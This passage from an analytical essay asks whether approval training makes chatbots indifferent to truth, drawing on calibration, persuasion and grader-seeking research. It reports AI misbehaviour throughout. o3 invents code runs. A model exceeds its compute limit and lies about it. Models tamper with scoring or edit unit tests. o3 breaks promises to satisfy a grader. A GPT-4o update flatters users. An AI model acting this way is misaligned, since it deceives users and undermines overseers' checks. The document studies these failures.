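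One of their remedies changes how training uses the model's stated confidence $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. It scores the answer without the confidence statement, compares that score $\hat r$ with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores, and sets the reward to

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

If the model's stated confidence is 90%, an answer that scores one point above average gets an extra 0.8 points, and one that scores a point below average loses 0.8. This adjustment improved calibration while keeping accuracy about the same. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. It trains the model to be confident in answers the reward model scores highly, so the model's confidence tracks the truth only as well as the raters' judgments did.

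### Calibration before and after training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence from a commercial model. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right. Post-training, which included RLHF, made this match significantly worse. But RLHF also made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common misconceptions and could make it hedge too much on harmless requests, so it didn't simply make the model more confident and less truthful.

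*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the effects of two training stages by comparing three versions of one small model. The pretrained version and a version fine-tuned on sample answers were both better calibrated than a version that had also been trained on preferences. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six newer open-weight models but didn't separate the stages. The chat versions had higher average accuracy than the pretrained versions (73% versus 68%), but also a higher average calibration error (0.22 versus 0.06). They were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

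Most of these results concern internal probabilities, which users don't see. Training can distort those probabilities even if raters are perfect judges. Suppose answer A is right on 75% of a group of questions, answer B is right on the rest, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. It starts out giving A 75% of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, A earns half a point more than B on average, and training with $\beta = 0.2$ makes the model give A 97% of the time. The model now almost always gives the answer more likely to be right, which is what most users want, but the probability that it says A no longer matches the chance that A is right. So a loss of calibration after RLHF doesn't by itself show that raters rewarded unwarranted confidence.

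### Confidence in models from 2026

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Some questions were nearly impossible, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is 90% confident gets 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. A model that guessed among four options and always said 25% would average 0.1875.

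Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored about the same, at 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, mostly because it was severely overconfident, while Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Brier scores also depend on knowledge, so they don't measure calibration alone.

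Sánchez gave six models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the folder contained only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 83% of the time. It never reported less than 90%. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more, and when it reported at least 90%, its confidence averaged 94.5% and it was right 95% of the time. The test is small. Sánchez also later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the figures probably overstate overconfidence.

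A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 ranked first on a test of factual recall but only 15th on how often it declined or admitted ignorance instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Approval training may not be the cause, because most benchmarks also reward guessing, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

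### How people judge a chatbot's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely an AI's answers were to be right, given only its explanations. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the standard explanations did worse, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

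The overestimate may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, whereas OpenAI reported 70% on the full test. Someone who judged GPT-3.5 by its usual performance would have expected too much. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

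In a further experiment, people trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra length didn't help them spot errors. They trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's judgments were better calibrated, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The matched wording didn't help them choose better answers, probably because most of them didn't know the subjects, but someone who knows that an answer is doubtful can at least look it up.

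### Exploiting trust and disappointing it

A stopped clock disappoints people who rely on it without exploiting them, whereas a hoverfly exploits the birds that leave it alone. The fly can't sting, but natural selection favoured its wasp-like stripes because birds treat such stripes as a warning.

People take confidence as a sign of knowledge. If training favoured an unwarranted confident tone for that reason, the tone exploits their trust. It is then manipulative on Klenk's criterion, because its function is to convince people and not to show them how far they can rely on the answer. Three findings suggest that approval training can work this way. Crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers, reward models gave higher scores to identical answers stated more confidently, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

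If a chatbot is overconfident because it learned something false, or because its developers trained it to give its best guess, it only disappoints the people who trust it. A calibration score can't distinguish these cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.5% might come from raters who liked confident answers, from tests that reward guessing, or from both. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model on the same questions, with the preference for assertive wording removed from one copy's reward, and comparing how confident each sounds when it is wrong.

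### Discounts and disclaimers

People may be misled by a chatbot's confidence even if, as a defender of approval training might argue, they know not to take it literally. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply still affected their judgment of the quarrel about as much. The right discount also varies from model to model. Subtracting 15 points would suit GPT-5.6 Sol in Sánchez's test, but it would make Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence less accurate, since that model was already underconfident on the other test. A uniform discount also doesn't show people which answers to check, because it lowers every "98%" to "83%".

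A general disclaimer has the same weakness, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 report advised "great care" with the model's output, especially when the stakes are high. Such a warning may lead some people to check more often. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test one, and the hedges that helped in their experiment varied with the model's confidence in each answer. Klenk argues that disclaimers may counter hidden influence but not other kinds of manipulation. On Moran's account, a disclaimer might even withdraw the assurance that makes testimony worth believing, but people will still respond to the answer's tone.

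Developers can't make every hedge accurate. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence typically distinguishes right from wrong answers to factual questions with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of the paper's examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. It could instead give those answers and say it isn't sure, but raters would have to stop penalizing it for hedging.

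## Whether arguing true and false positions equally well shows indifference

If people can barely tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, it may be able to talk them into a mistake as easily as out of one, and some experiments have found roughly this. One might infer that truth plays no part in how such a chatbot persuades, and therefore that the chatbot is indifferent to truth.

Philosophers used to expect truth to give a speaker an advantage in argument. Aristotle wrote in the *Rhetoric* that true and just things naturally tend to prevail over their opposites, so if judges decide wrongly, the speakers are to blame. The blogger Scott Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for the good side, at least in ideal conditions. Ravid's *Asymmetric Weapons* (2021) traces the term to him.

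The truth advantage measures how much truth helps:

$$A = E_{\text{true}} - E_{\text{false}}.$$

$E_{\text{true}}$ is how far a system moves people towards a true position when it argues for one, and $E_{\text{false}}$ is how far it moves them towards a false one. The truth advantage is $E_{\text{true}} - E_{\text{false}}$. If people are 50% confident that antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot might lower one group's confidence to 38% by arguing against the claim and raise a similar group's to 62% by arguing for it. Both effects are 12 points, so the truth advantage is zero. If the false argument had raised confidence only to 54%, the truth advantage would be 8 points, and something about the truth must have helped, such as better evidence or objections that people thought of themselves. A negative value would mean that the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for the false position.

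### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo talked to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and the model argued against it for three rounds. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims by the model as true.

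The journal *Science* later warned readers about inconsistent screening and stray rows in the public data, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In the correction data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, the main analyses cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. A political scientist at Dartmouth and his students have also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

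The model argued only against the theories, so the study can't measure a truth advantage, though it does contain a hint of one. In 1.2% of cases, people named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the model's arguments didn't measurably reduce their belief. This group is far too small to settle whether a truth advantage exists.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 people. Participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. An automatic fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them can be treated as arguing for the truth. The table shows how much belief changed in the direction the AI argued. The last three models were used in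 the fourth experiment, in which the researchers explicitly allowed the AI to invent evidence.

| Model | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 11.0 | 4.6 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | +9.2 |
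| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | −2.4 |

The differences between the averages in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The result also depends on what is measured. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publicly support a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI had argued against it, but rose by only about nine points when Claude or Grok had argued for it. Yet both models had changed beliefs at least as much when arguing for a theory as when arguing against one.

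The third row is a problem for inferring indifference to truth from a truth advantage near zero. It describes the same standard GPT-4o as the second row, with an added instruction to persuade by accurate and truthful arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of what it said in favour of the theories, so it must have had some ability to tell which claims were false. If the inference were sound, the extra instruction would have removed GPT-4o's indifference. It is more plausible that the instructions determined how far the model's knowledge affected what it said.

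About half of the 6.4-point truth advantage came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions. In 15% of its assignments to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it complied, the advantage was only 3.1 points. It could still raise belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, the same paltering that Liang and colleagues found in their shopping chatbot.

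### A quiz with paid persuaders

Even when questions have known answers, how to calculate the truth advantage isn't obvious. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer ten two-option questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader chatted with them and tried to steer them to one option, which was randomly chosen to be right or wrong. In all, 1,242 people took part.

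Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it steered them to the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it steered them to the wrong one, a 43-point advantage for the truth. A persuader with no effect would show a 40-point advantage, because people who worked alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong one 29.8% of the time.

It's fairer to compare accuracy with that of people working alone. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, to 82.4%, when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it by 15.1 points, to 55.1%, when it argued for the wrong one. This gives a truth advantage of −2.9 points, but accuracy had only 30 points of room to rise and 70 to fall. Comparing odds allows for this difference. Claude multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.99 when it argued for the right answer and divided them by 1.92 when it argued for the wrong one, so the truth advantage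 is close to zero.

Even the sign of the truth advantage is uncertain. When Claude argues for the right answer, anyone who follows it answers correctly, so it is hard to see why 88.6% of answers followed Claude but only 82.4% were correct. If the higher figure is the right one, the truth advantage is positive on all three measures. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gave a clearer result, with a gain of 8.3 points when it argued for true answers and a loss of 17.5 points when it argued for false ones.

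### Barristers and their instructions

The human persuaders in the quiz raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by 7.8 points when they argued for the wrong one, so their truth advantage was zero. This doesn't show that they didn't care about truth, because the researchers had told them which side to take and paid them for winning.

A good barrister can defend either party, and a debate coach may argue both sides of a question on the same day. These are abilities, whereas indifference is a disposition, which shows in what someone does when nobody has assigned them a side. Aristotle thought that people should be able to argue both sides of a question so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly. He added that a person's purpose, not his skill, makes him a sophist.

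In the experiments, the researchers assigned the AI's side at random, so it was their design that kept reasons from playing any part in the choice. If a political campaign gave a chatbot the same instructions, the chatbot's conversations would probably count as manipulative by Klenk's criterion, but the indifference would be the campaign's. The chatbot's part would be going along with the instructions, which may be a serious fault, as it would be in an employee. But a model can acquire that fault from training to follow instructions, without anyone rewarding it for being liked.

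### Listeners who can't tell the difference

A truth advantage near zero can also arise because listeners don't distinguish accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations in which people, AI systems or a neutral chatbot talked with members of the public. On British policy questions, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. Policy positions aren't simply true or false, so the study doesn't report a truth advantage, but the individual claims could be checked. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up ($r = 0.05$). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

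The number of claims seems to have mattered more. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. A scrupulous persuader and an unscrupulous one could have the same effect on listeners like these by making the same number of claims.

In the conspiracy experiments, over three quarters of standard GPT-4o's claims for a theory weren't clearly false, so there were also fewer lies to catch than one might expect. If listeners had spotted and ignored every clearly false claim, and all the other claims were equally persuasive, the truth advantage would have been only about 2.5 points by the paper's figures, which is within that experiment's margin of error. (The same calculation for the model without safeguards gives 2.0 points, which the data do rule out.)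 So a result near zero needn't mean that lies worked as well as truths.

When listeners know more, true claims can become more persuasive than false ones without any change in the persuader. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), truth and falsehood were equally persuasive when people began with low confidence, but falsehood did relatively worse when they were already confident in the truth. People can also learn during a conversation. In the quiz, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right ones didn't fall significantly. After quiz takers stayed confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%.

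A large truth advantage therefore doesn't prove good character either. Gorin's politician would have one in front of a panel of experts. To learn about the persuader, one has to compare different persuaders in front of the same kind of audience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a larger truth advantage for people than for AI. People were least persuasive when they argued for claims they knew to be false, perhaps because deliberate deception is difficult. This comparison is better evidence about AI than a truth advantage of zero on its own, since it suggests that lying reduces a model's persuasiveness less than a person's. But a persuader who lies well when asked to may still rarely choose to lie.

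### Persuading and being liked

Training for persuasion can make a model less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Prompting could reduce accuracy more than this training did. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight prompted strategies, but when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

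The errors were probably a by-product. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. If so, the errors have no function on the selected-effects theory, like the thumping of the heart, and selection favoured an impressive supply of information. The model could still be indifferent to reasons, because persuading people by piling up claims needn't depend on whether the claims support the conclusion.

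Fabrication may become more than a by-product under stronger optimization. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward small models only for shifting a listener's belief. With stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps.

None of this was approval training, and the difference matters most when someone is attached to a mistake. A reward for persuasion favours answers that change people's beliefs, while a reward for approval may favour answers that leave those beliefs unchanged. A model trained to persuade might invent a study to get a stubborn user to stop taking her antibiotics, but one trained to please would more likely tell her to keep taking them. The chatbots that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested behaved similarly, agreeing more with users who seemed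 closed to disagreement.

The two rewards can also differ when the persuasive effects are equal. In their first two experiments, Costello and colleagues found that people rated the AI that argued for their conspiracy theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5 in the first). These people already half-believed the theory, so an AI that argued against it also challenged their judgment. Training on such ratings would favour the conspiracy theory even if the truth advantage were zero. But a pooled comparison across all four experiments points in the opposite direction, so the preference may depend on the model and its instructions.

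The closest thing to evidence about ordinary training is a comparison of two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two were probably about the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the changes to OpenAI's later training. But they couldn't see how OpenAI trained the models, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the change was due to ratings.

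### What models do without an assigned side

Better evidence of a disposition would come from what a model does when nobody tells it what to argue, or when it resists instructions. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. It argued against the theory in 62.5%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Simple indifference to truth would not explain why the model switched sides.

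But the chatbot may have learned to oppose conspiracy theories as a category. A tester could check by telling it to argue that a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, never happened. If the chatbot tracks the truth, it should resist that instruction too.

Some studies have looked for persuasion that nobody requested. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) simulated users who doubted a claim and checked whether a small Qwen model tried to convince them. It never did so for plainly harmful claims, and steering its internal activity towards a sycophantic persona made little difference. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) found persuasive strategies in nearly all everyday conversations with chatbots, mostly appeals to logic or quantitative evidence. By that standard, explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses would presumably count as persuasion. Counting attempts therefore can't distinguish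 a chatbot that shows users the reasons for a claim from one that uses reasons for effect.

A more informative experiment would extend the stricter form of Plutarch's test. Researchers would give a model a file of evidence and a user's open question, without instructing it to persuade. They would vary the strength of the evidence, the side it supports, and the answer the user hopes for. The model's effect on the user should match the strength of the evidence. If the evidence justifies 60% confidence and the user ends up 95% sure, the model has persuaded her too much, even if the answer is true.

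## What models trained on checkable answers show by contrast

If training on approval makes chatbots careless about the truth, models trained on verifiable rewards should be less careless, because they get no reward for flattery or a confident tone. If these models still make things up, approval training isn't necessary for unsupported claims. It could still be one cause of them, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though some people who never smoked get it.

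OpenAI's o-series models are an obvious test. The company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train them to write a long private chain of thought before answering. Much of that training probably used maths and programming problems that a computer can mark.

### Work that o3 never did

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version Transluce tested couldn't run code, but it often told users that it had. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number and claimed to have used a program to find and test it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error. In another conversation it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce found that o-series models made false claims of this kind more often than OpenAI's GPT models, which had also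 been through preference training.

Raters might have rewarded the first claim because a user may be reassured to hear that someone has tested a number. The claim about the laptop is harder to explain this way. But a mathematician asked how he found a large prime would probably mention a computer, and o3 may have continued the conversation as a person would, a habit it could have learned in pretraining.

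Transluce suggested several causes, including sycophancy, since a model may go along with a user who assumes it can run code. Others are more specific to reasoning models. Rewarding right answers encourages guessing, and a model that trained with tools may carry on as if it still had them. Another possible cause is that the model can no longer see its chain of thought from earlier turns, so it has no record to check when a user asks how it found a number. It can admit that or invent a method, and a reward for the right number gives it no practice in admitting it.

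OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, also from April 2025, describes similar behaviour in tests by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. Apollo limited one model to 100 credits of computing time and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the original limit. Apollo had strongly nudged the models towards a goal, so the test shows what they may do under pressure to finish a task but doesn't measure how often they lie to users.

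The card also compares o3 with its predecessor, o1, on two sets of factual questions. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA contains about 4,000 short questions on many subjects. The last column of the table isn't in the card and is based on the assumption that the other two are shares of all questions, which seems likely because they never add up to more than 100%.

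| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |

OpenAI says this is because o3 "tends to make more claims overall", some right and some wrong. On PersonQA, o3 seems to have answered 29 more questions per 100 than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It would still score well above o1 on a test that counted only right answers. However, OpenAI trained both models by reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. The company said it needed more research to understand the cause.

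### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing someone's birthday. The guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer cost three points, the guess would earn

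$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-3) = -2.2.$$

In general, if an error loses $c$ points, a guess is worth making only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. That threshold is 75% when errors lose three points and zero when they lose none, so without a penalty any guess is better than none. Training a model to the optimum on such scores with $\beta = 0.2$ multiplies its odds of guessing the birthday instead of abstaining by 2.7 if there is no penalty, and divides them by about 60,000 if there is a three-point penalty.

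Kalai and colleagues direct this argument mainly at benchmarks. A model that signals uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers want high scores. But a training reward given only for right answers creates the same incentive to guess more directly.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that false claims arise in pretraining, before a rater or an automatic check rewards any answer. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then even if the text contains no errors, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them.

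Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how rewarding right answers affects how often a model abstains. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, giving one point for the right answer and nothing otherwise. Then they gave the models unanswerable questions. Some were maths problems with an essential fact removed, such as how fast a speaker reads a speech of unknown length. Others were factual, such as "where are all aliens located?" All four models abstained much less often than before training.

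The researchers also replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows how often the models then gave that answer when it was correct.

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | Factual, ordinary training | Factual, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
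| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (pretrained only) | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |

The repair worked well for every model except the smallest. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five points or less, though it fell by up to ten on one set of only 40 problems. But the solvable problems were all maths, so they didn't test whether the models had also begun to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

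The result supports Kalai and colleagues' account, because changing what earned the point restored most of the abstentions. It also makes the fault seem less like a general property of verifiable rewards, since developers can check for "I don't know" as easily as for a number if they know which questions have no answer.

Judging by current models, some developers seem to have found ways to do this, or something equivalent. The testing company Artificial Analysis scores models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. In November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong.

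Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all questions the model didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 have rates of about 4%, while the figures for Fable 5.2 imply a rate of more than half. Fable 5.2 leads because it answers more questions correctly, though it still usually guesses on the rest. By the same definition, o1's rate on PersonQA would have been 30% and o3's 80%, though the questions were different. The model with the third-lowest rate has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a model doesn't need broad knowledge to decline questions it can't answer.

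False reports of work have also become rarer, at least in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misreported what it had done four times as often as Astra. OpenAI made changes throughout training, from the pretraining text to how it graded answers, so we can't tell from these results which changes helped.

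### Models that aim at the grader

One version of Klenk's counterfactual test changes the raters' tastes while keeping the facts the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with an automatic grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They changed what a model believed the grader would reward and checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

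The researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals. One copy learned that OpenAI's code grader prefers single quotation marks and that the company's leaders prefer double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If both copies use the quotation marks they were taught the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leaders'. The researchers needed to include the leaders because a model trained only on the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. They chose matters of style so that neither option would make the code better.

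They applied this to four stages of o3's training, all from a capabilities-focused run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues then ran the test with honesty in place of quotation marks. The model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. At an early stage of training, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%. At a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%. The difference in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage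 and about 68 at the late one.

The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways. But the same documents had a larger effect on the later model, and the researchers looked for simpler explanations, such as better recall of the documents, without finding one that fit.

In one respect this makes the two kinds of training more alike. A model can do well under either by working out what will score highly, as Gorin's politician does with voters, and the late version of o3 seems to have learned to do so from rewards that needn't have involved anyone's approval. When a user asked it for a random odd number and a stray piece of text suggested that a grader wanted even ones, it answered 4. (The researchers picked this example for its clarity.)

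But the late model was trying to satisfy a grader, and the user wasn't the grader. A model can satisfy a program that runs unit tests without convincing a person of anything. If the grader is a person, or a reward model that predicts what people like, the same habit would become an effort to please. Most commercial chatbots go through both kinds of training, so a model that learned to serve graders on code could flatter users more deliberately in conversation. Nobody seems to have tested this. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers said the method could be used to study sycophancy but that they hadn't tried. The researchers also warn that a model may serve graders in one setting and not in another.

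### Separating the two kinds of training

Mixed training is a problem for the whole comparison. The public version of o3 presumably learned from people's preferences as well as from checked answers, so raters who liked reassuring accounts of finished work may have taught it to give such accounts. Its stories about laptops therefore can't show on their own that a model would tell them without approval training.

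The hallucination tax is better evidence, because two of the four models had been through pretraining only. They lost their willingness to abstain without any preference training, apart from whatever they had picked up from chatbot answers in their pretraining text. Højmark and colleagues also studied two models before and after Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks marked by unit tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The researchers also tested whose preference the models followed when the grader and other parties disagreed on a matter of style. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by 33 percentage points on average before this training and by 86 afterwards. For Kimi K2.5 the figure rose from 2 to 15. Both models had probably been through preference training earlier, but the change came from the training on unit tests.

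So approval training isn't necessary for confident guessing or for satisfying a grader. It is less clear whether it's necessary for inventing a story and defending it. Halstead and Westover have a different explanation for similar behaviour in o3-mini, which sometimes claimed to have carried out a long calculation exactly as the user asked when it hadn't. They suspect deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about its written policies, though they list other hypotheses. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a pretrained model on checks alone and another on checks and ratings, then take away their tools and ask both how they got their answers.

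### What a check leaves alone

A check on the final answer gives the same score to every response that reaches the same conclusion. Suppose a model gets a certain question right half the time and cites an invented source in one response out of five, whether or not the answer is right. Training with one point for a right answer and $\beta = 0.2$ makes it right 99% of the time. It still cites an invented source in one response out of five, because the citations don't affect the score.

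Suppose instead that raters judge the responses, and consider only responses with the right answer. If the raters don't look up sources and, in 60% of comparisons, prefer a response that cites one, the same training raises the share with invented sources from 20% to about 65%. If they look up the sources and reject invented ones 80% of the time, the share falls to about 0.02%. Approval training can therefore make explanations much worse or much better, while checking only the answer does neither. This fits what Wen and colleagues found when they rewarded only correct answers, which left people with unconvincing explanations.

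The check can still affect the reasoning that leads to an answer, since sound steps reach the right answer more often. It can also reward cheating that it fails to detect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked o3 to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing how the program's speed was measured. Developers can respond by checking more. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut, because the final output may look correct either way.

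By Klenk's criterion, the kind of training matters even when users read the same words. An invented source that remains because no check covered it may mislead readers as badly as one that raters rewarded. But the check did not give it the function of convincing readers, so it is closer to soft bullshit than to manipulation. If raters had preferred the response because the source made it more convincing, part of the source's function would be to persuade readers.

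## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

The best-documented case of users' ratings making a commercial chatbot worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them absurdly. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two statements on the episode.

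One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and the chatbot responded with lines praising hunger, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

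Both users were testing the chatbot, so they already knew what a good answer would look like. Someone who sincerely believes in her café lacks that knowledge and may take the same reply for an honest opinion.

### How the update tipped towards agreement

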